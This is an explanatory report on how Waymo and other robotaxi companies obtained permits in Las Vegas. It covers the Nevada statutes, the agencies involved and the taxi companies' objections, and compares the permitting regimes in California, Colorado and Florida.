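Waymo needed approval from two Nevada agencies before it could sell rides in Las Vegas. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) regulates the car, and the Nevada Transportation Authority, a three-member commission, licenses the business. According to Secret Las Vegas, Waymo had to certify its own operations to the DMV and obtain a certificate of compliance. The DMV relies largely on the company's own word for this step. Waymo also needed the Authority's permit for an autonomous vehicle network company, Nevada's legal category for a business that sells rides in driverless cars through an app. The Authority's chairman ruled in July 2026 that it doesn't consider a company's safety record when it issues a permit.

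### How the law developed

Nevada's original law on autonomous vehicles, *Chapter 482A* of the Nevada Revised Statutes (2011), had only seven sections. Five were definitions, including one of artificial intelligence, and another covered the rules that the DMV was to write. The last dealt with a driver's license endorsement for people who operated such cars, so legislators still had a human driver in mind. The 2013 version of *Chapter 482A* included new sections on insurance and safety during testing, and one that shielded manufacturers from liability for certain damages.

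The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 69* (2017) allowed companies to carry passengers in fully autonomous vehicles and provided for their regulation. Under the current *NRS 482A.200* of the Nevada Revised Statutes, which replaced a section on license endorsements with the same number, no state traffic law requires a human driver in a fully autonomous vehicle while its system is driving. The system is treated as performing the physical acts that the law would otherwise require of a driver.

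The 2017 act also created chapter 706B, which covers the companies that sell the rides. The DMV did not repeal at least one of its 2012 rules until March 2019, according to the Nevada Administrative Code's *Section 482A.150*. Few companies seem to have used the new system since then. When Uber's subsidiary Aviari applied in 2026, the draft order numbered the permit 004.

*Chapter 706B* of the Nevada Revised Statutes (2026) records only one amendment since 2017, a 2025 change to a section on carriers with state health contracts. Legislators made a larger addition to the law on ride-hailing companies such as Uber and Lyft. By 2025, *Chapter 706A* of the Nevada Revised Statutes (2025) defined a "monitored autonomous vehicle", its monitor and its provider. Those terms suggest self-driving cars that a person is responsible for watching, which isn't how Waymo runs its service.

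### What the car must be able to do

Chapter 482A of the Nevada Revised Statutes applies to the car regardless of who owns it. Under *NRS 482A.080* (2020), the DMV can't register an autonomous vehicle without the federal label on which a manufacturer certifies that the vehicle meets US safety standards. The car must also be able to obey Nevada's traffic laws, unless the DMV grants an exemption.

Nevada statute *NRS 482A.080* requires a fully autonomous vehicle to be able to reach a "minimal risk condition" if its driving system fails. In practice this usually means stopping, preferably out of traffic. Waymo's backup computer is meant for such failures. The 2020 text introduces its requirements with a reference to cars running "with a human operator", but the clause on system failure specifically covers fully autonomous vehicles.

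The requirement covers system failures, so it does little about a car that gets stuck while its system is working. It also doesn't guarantee that a stopped car will be out of the way. Waymo's cars could meet the requirement and still block a street, as dozens of them did in San Francisco on July 4.

The DMV has limited power to demand more. *NRS 482A.100* of the Nevada Revised Statutes (2020) let the DMV require manufacturers to certify that their cars comply with the chapter, but did not let it add requirements for testing or operation. New rules also could not take effect for at least 180 days. Under that text, the DMV could ask Waymo to certify that its cars can obey traffic law, but it probably couldn't set a maximum crash rate, because the legislature hadn't set one.

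### What the company must do

Chapter 706B covers companies that connect passengers with fully autonomous vehicles "for compensation", which probably explains how Waymo could carry employees without a driver before the Authority voted. Engadget's *Nevada allows Uber, Tesla and Waymo to start paid robotaxi service* reported that Waymo had permission to go driverless in July and that the August permit let it charge for rides. It isn't completely clear whether free rides are exempt, though. *Tesla asked Las Vegas for 5,000 robotaxi permits* (Gioino, 2026) reported that Zoox began with a permit for free rides only, which would seem unnecessary if free rides needed no permit.

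Companies set their own fares. They must publish their rates and how they calculate fares, offer an estimate before the passenger gets in, and accept only electronic payment. They can't charge a passenger more because of a disability. Under the Nevada Revised Statutes, the Authority's only power over fares is to cap them during an emergency.

Nevada requires a company to ask whether a passenger needs a wheelchair-accessible car, but doesn't require it to own one. A company that has none must direct the passenger to another provider, if there is one.

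Nevada prohibits unnecessarily long routes, but the Authority can't count a detour as a violation if it is consistent with the car's operational design domain, meaning the places, roads, speeds and weather the car is designed for. This exception probably matters to Waymo. If the company keeps its cars off Interstate 15, a slow trip up the Strip is legal even if the freeway would have been cheaper for the passenger.

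Each company needs at least $1.5 million of insurance per crash, for injuries, deaths and property damage combined. This minimum applies from when the company accepts a ride request until the last passenger is out of the car. It applies to an empty Waymo driving to a pickup but not to one returning to charge, which is still subject to other motor vehicle laws.

A company must report its number of crashes, along with the highest, lowest and average amounts paid for injuries and for property damage, for its first six months and again for its first 12 months. Companies don't have to give the miles driven or who was at fault, so these reports wouldn't be enough to calculate a crash rate. The reports are meant to help the Authority judge whether $1.5 million of insurance is enough. The individual reports are confidential, and the Authority gives legislators only combined figures. The section requires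 no further reports after the first year.

The Authority can suspend or revoke a permit, or fine a company up to $100,000 per violation, but only if the violation is willful and endangers the public in a way unrelated to chapter 482A. A software error that sends a car into a closed lane would probably meet neither condition, so the DMV or the federal government would have to deal with it.

### Who decides what

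Local governments have very little power over robotaxis. Under chapter 706B, a city or county can't require a company to get a special local permit, charge it a special tax or fee, or impose any rule that doesn't apply to drivers in general, but it can require an ordinary business license. The chapter contains no state tax on fares, though certain taxes in other chapters still apply. To fund their regulation, permit holders pay the Authority an annual assessment based on their gross revenue in Nevada.

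This matters most to Clark County because nearly all the streets in Waymo's service area are county streets. A county spokesperson told Gioino that the county doesn't authorize the service but is "directly impacted", citing the fire department, business licensing and the airport. In August, the county was still working out how to handle the service.

Nevada law makes an exception for airports, which can require a permit, charge a fee and set other conditions. The Clark County Department of Aviation can therefore keep a robotaxi company out of Harry Reid International Airport even if the company has a state permit.

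The Taxicab Authority, a separate state agency, controls the number of taxis in Clark County but doesn't regulate Waymo. Under *Nevada Revised Statutes 706.88398*, it must let a taxi company use driverless cars if the company gets the necessary permits from the Transportation Authority and also follows the taxi rules, which don't apply to Waymo.

Vehicle safety standards are federal. NHTSA can exempt unusual vehicles from them, as it did for Zoox's robotaxi, which has no steering wheel or pedals. Waymo's Ojai kept its steering wheel. NHTSA has also responded with investigations and recalls when autonomous cars passed school buses or got in the way of first responders, according to PBS's *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*.

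| Body | What it decides | Main limit on its power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NHTSA | vehicle standards, exemptions and recalls | doesn't license ride services |
| Nevada DMV | registration and compliance with chapter 482A | could not add requirements of its own under the 2020 text |
| Nevada Transportation Authority | company permits, fleet ceilings and operating areas | can't regulate matters in chapter 482A |
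| Taxicab Authority | the number of taxis in Clark County, and taxi companies' use of driverless cars | has no power over Waymo |
| Clark County Department of Aviation | access to the county's airports | has no say elsewhere |
| Cities and the county | business licenses and general traffic rules | can't single out robotaxi companies |

### The taxi companies' objections

Waymo's application drew organized opposition from eight companies in the taxi business, including Nevada Yellow Cab, Checker Cab and Star Cab. Their filings are attached to the Nevada Transportation Authority's *Meeting Notice and Agenda* (2026). Together they run more than 1,000 taxis in Clark County, which they described as nearly half the taxis on Las Vegas roads. The county has about 3,530 authorized taxis, so nearly half would be closer to 1,700, unless many of the authorized taxis aren't in use.

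On July 16, the last day for objections, the companies asked to become a party to the case. They argued that the state has limited the number of taxis for decades because too many can worsen congestion, lower the quality of service and lead operators to cut costs in unsafe ways. Waymo wanted 1,000 cars and Tesla 5,000, far more than the whole taxi fleet. Regulators fix taxi fares, but the companies couldn't tell how Waymo would set its prices. They argued that it would be unfair to regulate one part of the market tightly and leave another part offering the same service unregulated.

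The companies also raised safety concerns. Waymo had recently recalled nearly its whole US fleet because cars had entered closed highway construction zones, its cars had needed towing in San Francisco on July 4, and NHTSA had demanded information about interference with emergency crews. The companies said such conditions are common in Las Vegas. They argued that the Authority should let experienced local operators test Waymo's account of its technology, though they did not claim that the account was wrong.

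Finally, the companies objected to Waymo blacking out parts of its application, including where it intended to operate, and said that whole pages were missing.

Waymo replied on July 23 that the companies had used the wrong procedure, since the rules at that stage allowed only a protest. It also argued that legislators had expressly exempted driverless ride companies from chapter 706, the source of the taxi limits. It pointed out that taxis have other protections, since robotaxis on call generally can't stand or park within 50 feet of a taxi stand and their operators can't solicit passengers. On safety, Waymo said that running ordinary taxis gives a company no expertise in self-driving systems and that the petition merely repeated news reports.

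Waymo's weakest claim was that it isn't in "the same on-demand taxi market". Waymo is legally different from a taxi service because its passengers have to use the app, but the two compete for the same trips, such as those between resorts.

Vaughn Hartung, the Authority's chairman, rejected the petition on July 28. He agreed that it was premature, but he also considered it as a protest and found no valid objection. Chapter 706B bars the Authority from applying the taxi limits or the broader duty to protect the transportation market that the companies had cited. He wrote that the law does not make an applicant's "historical safety performance" a criterion for the first permit. He added that even if the incidents happened as described, they didn't show that the application was incomplete or that Waymo had failed to meet a requirement.

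Hartung had read the full application the day before, with an attorney and the deputy commissioner present, and ruled that Waymo had withheld only what it was entitled to. Outsiders can't check his ruling because they can't see the full application.

Hartung's reading of the law seems right. Once an applicant qualifies, the Authority "shall issue" a permit within 30 days, and the law explicitly bars using chapter 706, so the taxi companies' real dispute was with the legislature. His answer on safety is less reassuring. He noted that the Authority can suspend or revoke a permit later, but that power doesn't extend to dangers that fall under chapter 482A, which covers most problems with a driving system.

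A permit is weak evidence of how well a car drives. To get one, Waymo had to submit a complete application, carry insurance and show that its cars had passed inspection. The inspection is the closest thing to a safety test in chapter 706B, and the company can do it itself. The inspection must confirm that each car works properly and safely under state and federal law, but a car in working order can still drive badly in traffic. The Authority didn't compare Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers, so its approval isn't evidence for or against Waymo's safety claims.

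The taxi companies tried again on August 13, filing a protest and a petition against Aviari. Hartung rejected both the next day. Their safety evidence was weaker in this case because it concerned Waymo and Tesla, not Aviari. Their complaint about access to documents was stronger, because they had not received even a redacted copy of Aviari's application by the August 13 deadline for protests. The Authority had promised to respond to their records request by August 14. Hartung ruled that the right to public records was a separate matter and did not entitle the companies to delay the permit.

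### The August 20 vote

Because of Hartung's orders, the Authority held no formal hearing where opponents could present evidence. The commissioners decided the applications at an ordinary public meeting, where anyone could comment for up to three minutes. The meeting had dozens of other items on its agenda and lasted four hours, according to Alvarez (2026) in *Tesla gets Nevada approval for up to 5,000 Robotaxis*.

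The commissioners unanimously approved all three companies, as the Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026) announced the next day. Each company may sell rides in Clark County, but its fleet size is limited for 12 months after it receives its permit.

| Company | Cars requested | First-year ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
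| Tesla | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Waymo | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Aviari (Uber) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Total | 7,000 | 7,000 |

All three companies got what they had asked for. Their combined ceiling is about twice the number of authorized taxis, but it is a poor forecast of how many robotaxis will be on the road. Dnistran reports in *Nevada Opens The Door To Thousands Of Paid Robotaxis* that Tesla engineer Eric Early told the commissioners 5,000 had "always been a ceiling" and that the company would be very happy with 2,500 within a year. Waymo opened with a few dozen cars, and 40 would be 4% of its allowance.

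Several reports gave the total number of robotaxis permitted in Nevada as 8,000. Herger's *8,000 Robotaxis Permitted in Nevada* (2026) put that number above a table that adds up to 7,000, and the OECD's *Nevada Approves Large-Scale Robotaxi Deployment by Tesla, Uber, and Waymo* (2026) repeated it in an AI-generated summary. The figure seems to have come from a TechCrunch article. Ranked News' *Tesla, Uber, and Waymo all get the OK* (2026) summarizes that article and has the same mismatch. Zoox's existing permit, for 100 cars, is too small to explain the difference. Someone may have counted Uber's 1,000 cars twice, once for each of its partners, Motional and Zoox, or TechCrunch may have made an arithmetic mistake.

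Before putting cars into service, the companies must provide inspection documents and proof of insurance, submit their rates and let the Authority review their apps. They must also follow the rules on accessibility, discrimination, receipts and reporting. The commissioners required each company to give first responders a 24-hour emergency contact. Aviari's draft order didn't include this condition, so the commissioners may have added it at the meeting. It is a sensible response to one of the taxi companies' concerns, but it doesn't prevent cars from getting in the way.

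The companies need the Authority's approval before they change their operational design domain, their operating parameters or their geofence, the mapped boundary that the cars stay inside. The official announcement limits all three companies to Clark County, but Engadget reported that Tesla could operate throughout Nevada if it notified the Authority. Waymo may not need another approval every time it expands, because the area in its order could be larger than the 24 square miles it serves. Waymo kept its planned operating area confidential, so the public can't easily tell whether it is larger.

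According to the Nevada Department of Business & Industry, a company must start operations within 120 days after getting its permit. Aviari's draft order instead gave the company 120 days from the date of the order to meet the conditions for a permit, after which the deputy commissioner could cancel the approval. Counted from August 20, that period would end on December 18. The commissioners may have changed the wording, or the final orders may contain both deadlines, but the difference did not affect Waymo.

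The Authority can be stricter than it was on August 20. A month earlier, it gave Tesla an interim permit that allowed only 10 cars, limited them to 45 miles an hour and required human supervision, Gioino reported. The full permit replaced that order. So the commissioners seem to have some room to limit how robotaxis operate, even if they can't judge the technology or reject a qualified applicant because of its record.

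### Waymo's path from application to first ride

Waymo applied in early June 2026, after its cars had been driving in Las Vegas for seven months. The Nevada Transportation Authority's *Notice of Application* (2026) made the request public on June 16 and opened a 30-day period for protests.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Days since the notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 16 | The Authority publishes Waymo's request for 1,000 cars | 0 |
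| July 8 | Waymo announces that driverless employee rides will start soon | 22 |
| July 16 | The taxi companies file their petition on the last day for protests | 30 |
| July 28 | Hartung rejects the petition | 42 |
| August 20 | The commissioners approve the application | 65 |
| September 14 | Waymo carries its first invited riders | 90 |
| October 21 | Waymo begins airport trips | 127 |

Waymo presumably had its DMV certificate by the time it began carrying employees without a safety driver. It was therefore able to test its driverless service while its application to charge for rides was pending.

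The protest period and the wait for a vote took up most of the 90 days. The law's 30-day limit didn't prevent this, because it applies only once the Authority has a complete application and has decided that the company qualifies. Waymo started public service 25 days after the vote. The commissioners didn't have to vote again, since staff could issue the permit after verifying that Waymo met the conditions. If Waymo's order resembled Aviari's draft, Waymo had to submit an affidavit and an inspection report for every car, which is much less work for a few dozen cars than for 1,000.

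Airport service at Harry Reid took longer to begin because Waymo needed permission from the county's Department of Aviation as well as the state's approval. Waymo's application had named both Harry Reid and the smaller Henderson Executive Airport. It began serving Harry Reid 62 days after the vote. Henderson Executive is outside its service area.

If Waymo charged its first invited riders, it must have received its permit between August 20 and September 14. Its first crash report to the Authority would then be due between March 20 and April 14, 2027, and its second about six months later. The Authority's next summary for legislators after those deadlines is due by December 1, 2027.

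## Permits in California, Colorado and Florida

Waymo needed approval from two state agencies before it could sell rides in San Diego, and a state carrier permit to sell them in Denver. Florida has no permit for driverless ride services, so in Tampa Waymo mainly had to insure its cars and follow the state's ride-hailing law. None of the three cities could refuse the service.

### California's two agencies

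California divides permitting between a DMV and a commission, as Nevada does, but California's DMV has more control over the driving. A company must describe its operational design domain to the DMV, which issues a deployment permit only if it is satisfied that the cars don't pose an unreasonable risk of crashes or injuries. The company needs the DMV's approval again before it enters new territory.

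The Public Utilities Commission then decides whether the company can charge passengers. It regulates Waymo as a charter-party carrier, the category for limousines and charter buses, while the DMV regulates the driving. The commission's main requirement is a passenger safety plan that explains how riders will find the right car, reach Waymo's staff during a trip and get help if someone threatens them, and how this will work for people with disabilities.

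The commissioners themselves voted to approve Waymo's first application in August 2023, after eight months. Later changes go to the commission's staff, who check only whether a request fits the commissioners' existing rules. The San Diego request went through this staff review, so its opponents had few grounds for objecting.

### The approval for San Diego

California's DMV approved the new territory and the Ojai vehicle on November 21, 2025. Waymo sent its revised safety plan to the California Public Utilities Commission on January 28, 2026, and the commission's staff approved it on August 14, according to *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). Waymo could charge for rides from that day, and it carried its first public riders in San Diego 18 days later.

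The approval added 12 counties to the six Waymo already had, according to *Robotaxis Make Headway in California*, an R Street Institute opinion piece that welcomed the decision and called it fairly rapid for a state bureaucracy. But the staff took 198 days to approve it, compared with 42 days for Waymo's similar request to expand to Los Angeles in 2024 and 54 days for the one that included San José in 2025.

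The staff's questions caused part of the delay. They suspended the request for further review, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status*, and on May 1 they asked Waymo how it keeps unaccompanied children out of its cars and protects riders during major disruptions. Waymo answered two weeks later, describing its age checks, detection of minors inside the car and incident response teams. On July 4, dozens of its cars were stranded in San Francisco. The staff found Waymo's answer sufficient and did not mention the incident in their decision.

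Waymo had 29 letters of support in the first round, from groups including Mothers Against Drunk Driving, the California Bicycle Coalition, several chambers of commerce and organizations for blind people. Two bodies protested, and neither was the City of San Diego or a labor union.

One protest came from the San Diego Metropolitan Transit System (MTS), which runs the area's buses and trolleys and also regulates taxis. MTS feared that stopped robotaxis would block streets or trolley tracks, and cited the San Francisco power outage of December 2025 as an example. It also argued that Waymo would harm the taxi industry, and that cities and counties should have a say in whether such services come to them. The other came from the MTS Taxicab Advisory Committee, which asked the commission to deny the request outright. The committee predicted lost jobs and damage to small businesses, and said that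 taxis already face more local oversight than app-based services.

Waymo replied that neither body had found a fault in its application or safety plan, and the staff agreed. A protest can succeed if, for example, the application contains material errors or would violate a statute, but it can't rest on a policy objection when the request follows the commission's existing rules. The staff therefore rejected both protests without deciding whether the fears behind them were justified. They assigned the safety question to the DMV and the questions about taxis and local control to a separate rulemaking.

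This is a sound reading of the procedure, but it left MTS with no useful place to raise its point about the trolley tracks, because the DMV had approved the expansion more than two months before Waymo's request to the commission gave MTS something to protest. The protest may still have had some effect, since the staff's question about disruptions in May raised a similar issue, although the staff didn't link it to the protest.

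### Why San Diego could not refuse

When the commission wrote its rules for paid driverless service in 2020, it declined to give cities a veto. San Francisco later challenged Waymo's first permit in court and lost. The law firm Perkins Coie's *CPUC Did Not Abuse its Discretion* reports that the court found no abuse of discretion because Waymo's application met the commission's requirements. San Diego would have had to win the argument that San Francisco lost, with less experience of robotaxis.

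Airports are the exception. A company needs an airport's consent to carry passengers there without a driver, and must document that consent to the commission. In San Diego a regional airport authority holds this power, so it doesn't help the city government much.

On September 4, Commissioner Matthew Baker proposed a draft decision in the rulemaking to which the staff had referred the protesters. The draft, the California Public Utilities Commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), would require companies to plan for the particular risks passengers face at airports, and would make each airport's written permission public. The commissioners could vote on it as early as October 8.

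The draft would give cities little say. Local branches of the Service Employees International Union had asked that any company whose permit the state had suspended be required to get local agencies' approval before returning. Under Baker's proposal, the commission's staff could restore the permit once the DMV had restored its own and the company had shown that it had fixed the problem. Baker also did not propose the moratorium on commercial robotaxi service at airports that San Francisco's taxi workers had wanted.

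California requires more information than the other launch states. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* requires companies to give more detail about incidents and stopped cars than before. According to Highways News' *California strengthens driverless reporting detail requirements*, companies must report every collision to the commission and to NHTSA within one day, and their incident reports also cover traffic citations and stoppages. The stoppage reports are directly relevant to MTS's concerns, whereas Nevada's crash reports would not show that a car had blocked a trolley without hitting anything.

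### Colorado

Colorado has no equivalent of California's deployment permit. Under Senate Bill 213, a 2017 state law, a company can use an automated driving system if the system can obey every state and federal law that applies to its driving. A company needs approval from the State Patrol and the state transportation department only to test a system that can't meet this standard. The law also prevents cities and state agencies from setting standards for automated driving that differ from those for human drivers.

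When CBS News asked about Waymo, Denver's transportation department pointed to Colorado law and said it would work with the company as needed. Colorado's law on automated driving sets no boundary on where Waymo can drive, so the limits of the Denver service area are what Chuang called "self-imposed." Chuang also noted that the area seems to include part of Glendale, a small separate city that Denver surrounds. In San Diego, Waymo can't drive past the boundary that the California DMV has approved.

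Colorado's own Public Utilities Commission separately regulates carrying passengers for money and issues several classes of permit. According to its *Passenger Carrier FAQs*, the commission does not regulate the fares of "limited regulation carriers", a class that includes luxury limousines and charter buses. If Waymo's permit is in this class, the state does not control its fares in Denver.

Colorado taxi companies challenged Waymo's carrier permit, one part of its state permitting, on the grounds of unfair competition and safety, Axios reported on the day of the launch. Their arguments were much the same as those that failed in Nevada and California. Colorado Independent Drivers United, a union of taxi, ride-hailing and delivery drivers, objected that Waymo threatened its members' jobs. Waymo opened in Denver despite both objections.

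In 2025, Colorado legislators passed House Bill 1122, which would have required a driver with a commercial license in every self-driving heavy truck or other large commercial vehicle. Governor Jared Polis, who later endorsed Waymo's Denver launch, vetoed it. The bill wouldn't have affected Waymo's passenger service, because driving a four-seat minivan doesn't require a commercial license.

By December 2026, Colorado lawmakers were working on narrower problems. Doerfler (2026) reported in *Colorado lawmakers seek new rules for driverless cars* that they were considering how to ticket a car with no driver and what help disabled riders might need to board one. A robotaxi has no driver to accept a ticket or help a rider with a wheelchair. Ticketing matters more in Colorado than it would in California because Colorado did not examine Waymo's driving in advance and so depends more on enforcement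 afterwards.

### Florida

Florida's legislature removed the requirement for a human driver in 2019. The House passed the final bill 110 to 0, according to the Florida House of Representatives' *CS/HB 311 Autonomous Vehicles* (2019). The resulting statute, the Florida Senate's *Autonomous vehicles; operation; compliance with traffic and motor vehicle laws; testing* (2024), allows a fully autonomous car to run with nobody inside and treats the driving system as its operator.

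Florida's requirements for the car are much the same as Nevada's, including a safe stop if the driving system fails. The company must have at least $1 million of liability insurance while a car is available for rides or carrying passengers, under the Florida Senate's *Autonomous vehicles; insurance requirements* (2025). Nevada's minimum is $1.5 million.

The company otherwise follows the same law as Uber and Lyft, except for the parts that make sense only for a human driver. The Florida Senate's *Transportation network companies* (2024) requires it to disclose the fare or how it calculates the fare, offer an estimate if it hasn't disclosed the fare, send a receipt and keep a record of each ride for at least a year. It can't charge people more because of a disability. Ride-hailing companies must also send the state an accountant's report every two years, but it covers driver background checks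 and insurance notices to drivers, so it probably applies little or not at all to Waymo. The report also wouldn't include anything about how the cars drive.

After a crash, a human driver in Florida has to exchange details, help the injured and notify the police. A driverless car is exempt from these duties, including the duty to help the injured, if its owner promptly contacts the police or the car can alert them itself.

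Florida's 2019 law could limit which remote staff Waymo uses. It allows a car to run with nobody inside while someone elsewhere supervises or performs part of the driving, but that person must be in the United States and hold an American license. Half of Waymo's remote workers are abroad. Waymo says they only advise the software, and its cars probably don't depend on this provision, since the law separately lets a fully autonomous car drive itself. If a court decided that giving advice counts as supervising the driving, Waymo might have to use only its American staff for Tampa.

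The Florida House of Representatives' *HB 1469* (2026) would have made the Tampa service illegal. From July 1, the bill would have required a licensed person, ready to take control, in any autonomous vehicle carrying passengers for hire. It died in its first subcommittee on March 13, according to the Florida Senate's *HB 1469* (2026).

Florida's ban on local rules is broader than Colorado's. A local government can't impose any tax, fee, for-hire vehicle requirement "or other requirement" on autonomous vehicles or the companies that run them, though taxes and fees on ordinary cars still apply. Airports can charge reasonable fees and choose where cars wait and pick people up. The statute doesn't mention a right to refuse the cars, so Tampa's airport may have less bargaining power than those in Las Vegas and San Diego. Waymo was still negotiating with the Tampa airport in August (Gomez, 2026,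 *Driverless cars have touched down in Tampa. Here's what to know*).

Tampa therefore relies on the companies to share information voluntarily. Waymo gave city officials its timelines and planned service areas, and trained police officers and firefighters to deal with its cars. Brandon Campbell, who runs the city's mobility department, told Gomez that he knew of no meetings between local leaders and Tesla, which had already begun carrying passengers there.

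### The argument over local control

Supporters of state control want one set of rules. Florida's legislators wrote that they intended "uniformity of laws" across the state, and Waymo told California's regulators that city vetoes would create a patchwork. A short trip in Denver can pass through Glendale and back, and it would be awkward if the car needed a different permit in each city. Supporters also argue that a specialist state agency should judge driving systems.

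Supporters of local control base their case on local governments' role in managing streets. Washington has traditionally set vehicle standards, states have licensed drivers and local governments have regulated road use, according to Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026). A robotaxi company falls under all three, and Congress has not passed a law to settle who regulates what. MTS argued that local agencies should have a say beforehand because they have to deal with a blocked trolley line. In St. Petersburg, across the bay from Tampa, council member Corey Givens Jr. sees benefits in the technology but complained of being "preempted every which way". His colleagues voted unanimously to study what the city could still do, according to Connor's *Council to explore autonomous vehicle safety standards*.

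More than 16 states have overridden city law on autonomous vehicles, according to OPB's *Portland moves to regulate robotaxis* (2026). Portland's councilors wanted their own rules in place before Oregon's legislature met in 2027, and one favored requiring a human driver in every vehicle. A bill in Washington, D.C. would cap the number of robotaxis and tax them 15 cents a mile. These proposals give some support to the companies' warning about a patchwork of local rules.

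The case for state control is strongest for the driving system, which is the same in every city. It is weaker for street closures, trolley crossings and emergency access, where city staff know more than a state agency and have to deal with the problems. Giving cities a right to advance notice and a fixed contact would address some of these concerns without giving them a veto. Waymo voluntarily gave Tampa much of this.

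| | California | Colorado | Florida |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who approves driverless operation | the DMV, for a defined area and conditions | no advance approval if the system can obey the law | no advance approval beyond registering the car |
| Separate permission to charge fares | yes, from the Public Utilities Commission | yes, a carrier permit from the Public Utilities Commission | no, but ride-hailing law applies |
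| What the company must report to the state or police | collisions within a day, citations and stoppages | no regular reports under the 2017 law | crashes, promptly, to the police |
| What a city may do | comment, or protest on narrow grounds | apply the same standards as for human drivers | enforce ordinary traffic law |

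## Zoox, Motional, Tesla and Uber in Las Vegas

When Waymo opened in Las Vegas on September 14, 2026, Amazon's Zoox was the only company selling robotaxi rides there, according to a Reuters report on KSL. Motional, which Hyundai controls, joined them on December 2, when it removed the safety drivers from cars it runs for Uber. Tesla has permission for five times as many cars as Waymo but had not opened by early December.

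| Company | Driver | Paid or free | Area | Cars reported | How to book |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo | none | paid | 24 square miles around the Strip, plus the airport | "a few dozen" in September | Waymo's app, by invitation as of late October |
| Zoox | none | paid since August 10 | stops on the Strip, downtown, in the Arts District and at the airport | about 50 in August | Zoox's app, or Uber's if it assigns one |
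| Motional | none since December 2 | paid | pickup points on the Strip, downtown and in shopping districts | "a handful" in December | Uber's app, if it assigns one |
| Tesla | no public service yet | – | – | none in public service | – |
| Uber | uses Zoox's and Motional's cars | paid | depends on the partner | none of its own reported | Uber's app |

TechSpot's *Robotaxi race heats up in Las Vegas as Hyundai and Uber enter* (2026) says Waymo began charging fares in Las Vegas in September, so its invited riders paid almost from the start.

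The fleet sizes are the least reliable part of the table. The Zoox figure comes from *Tesla asked Nevada for 5,000 Vegas robotaxis and got 10* (Popa, 2026) and predates Zoox's expansion to the airport and downtown. None of the numbers seems to come from an independent count. Based on these numbers, Waymo and Zoox appear to have had fleets of about the same size in Las Vegas when Waymo opened there, although Waymo is far larger nationally.

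### Zoox

Zoox designed its car from scratch to carry passengers without a driver. It has no steering wheel or pedals, and passengers sit facing each other. Each rider can adjust the temperature at their own seat, and the car has a button for calling help in an emergency, according to The Robot Report.

Zoox came to Las Vegas in 2019. In 2023 it began carrying employees on public roads, at first around a loop of about a mile, Electronics360 reported. It opened free rides to the public on September 10, 2025, but only between five places, which the Las Vegas Review-Journal (2025) listed as Resorts World, Topgolf, New York-New York, Luxor and Area15, an entertainment complex. With so few stops, the early service was more like a small shuttle network than a taxi company.

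The rides stayed free for eleven months because Zoox lacked federal permission to charge. US vehicle safety standards assume a human driver, and some require equipment that the Zoox car doesn't have. Zoox was relying on an exemption for demonstrations, according to Particle.news' *Uber to Add Zoox Robotaxis in Las Vegas This Summer*, a machine-written summary from March 2026. By then NHTSA had opened a 30-day comment period on Zoox's request to use up to 2,500 cars commercially.

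NHTSA granted Zoox the commercial exemption on July 30, and Zoox began paid rides on August 10, according to Focal News' *Zoox Expands Robotaxi Service to Downtown Las Vegas and Arts District* (2026). Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox to Levy Fares, in US First for Controls-Free Taxis* (2026) describes them as the first paid US rides in robotaxis without human controls.

The exemption allows Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years, under an oversight framework that can change as its technology develops, according to TMTPost's *亚马逊旗下Zoox将在美国拉斯维加斯启动付费自动驾驶出行服务*, a Chinese news brief. Zoox could therefore deploy as many as 5,000 cars nationwide by the summer of 2028, a hundred times the fleet Popa reported in Las Vegas. But for now, its Nevada permit limits it to 100 cars there.

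Zoox's service has grown since it had five stops. It added the airport at the beginning of September, and on November 15 it announced service to downtown and the Arts District, both probably outside Waymo's area. It also extended its hours and now runs from 6 a.m. to 3 a.m. At the airport, it has stops near baggage claim at Terminals 1 and 3 and at Terminal 1 departures. Elsewhere, it uses designated rideshare areas, so riders may have to walk at either end of a trip.

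Zoox also has agreements with the Sphere, T-Mobile Arena and the organizers of the Formula 1 race. It became the race's official robotaxi partner on November 5, but rides to and from Grand Prix Plaza do not start until 2027, too late for spectators at the 2026 race.

In April 2025, before Zoox opened its public service in Las Vegas, one of its empty robotaxis and a passenger car collided in the city. The crash led Zoox to recall the software in 270 vehicles the next month. Electronics360 also describes an NHTSA investigation of two crashes in which motorcycles hit Zoox vehicles from behind after the vehicles braked suddenly. The agency cleared the company, but sudden braking is still a hazard to people following, even when the law blames the driver behind.

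Zoox's passenger totals are hard to interpret. In March 2026 the company reported more than 1 million autonomous miles and 300,000 riders, according to Particle.news. EV Magazine's *Zoox Robotaxi is Expanding in Las Vegas and San Francisco* later reported nearly 2 million miles and more than 350,000 riders. Focal News reported more than 3 million miles and nearly 1 million passengers by November 15.

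At face value, the rider counts mean Zoox carried roughly 50,000 people in its second million miles and about 650,000 in the next million or so. Busier cars could explain some of this thirteenfold increase, but probably not all of it. One of the earlier counts may have been out of date, or Zoox may have switched from counting each person once to counting every passenger on every trip.

If the March and November figures are comparable, Zoox averaged about 20,000 passengers a week over that period. Zoox counts each passenger, so a group of four adds four to its total, whereas Waymo usually reports rides. Zoox's figures also combine Las Vegas, San Francisco, Miami and Austin, and the company gave no separate figure for Las Vegas. The totals therefore don't show whether Zoox or Waymo now carries more people in the city.

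### Motional

Motional has been carrying the public in Las Vegas for much longer than Waymo or Zoox, but it had a person at the wheel until December 2. It worked first with Lyft and later with Uber. When it put its electric Hyundai Ioniq 5 on Uber's app in the city, it aimed to go driverless in 2023, according to Motional.

Motional missed that goal by about three years. In 2024 it stopped its commercial service and cut about 40% of its staff after its co-founder Aptiv, a car-parts supplier, withdrew funding, according to The Next Web's *Uber relaunches Motional robotaxis in Las Vegas* (2026). Late in 2025 it began giving supervised rides to its own employees in Las Vegas. On March 13, 2026, it returned to Uber's app, again with an operator in the driver's seat. Uber's subsidiary didn't win approval for a driverless permit until five months later, so the cars probably ran under Nevada's separate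 provisions for monitored autonomous vehicles.

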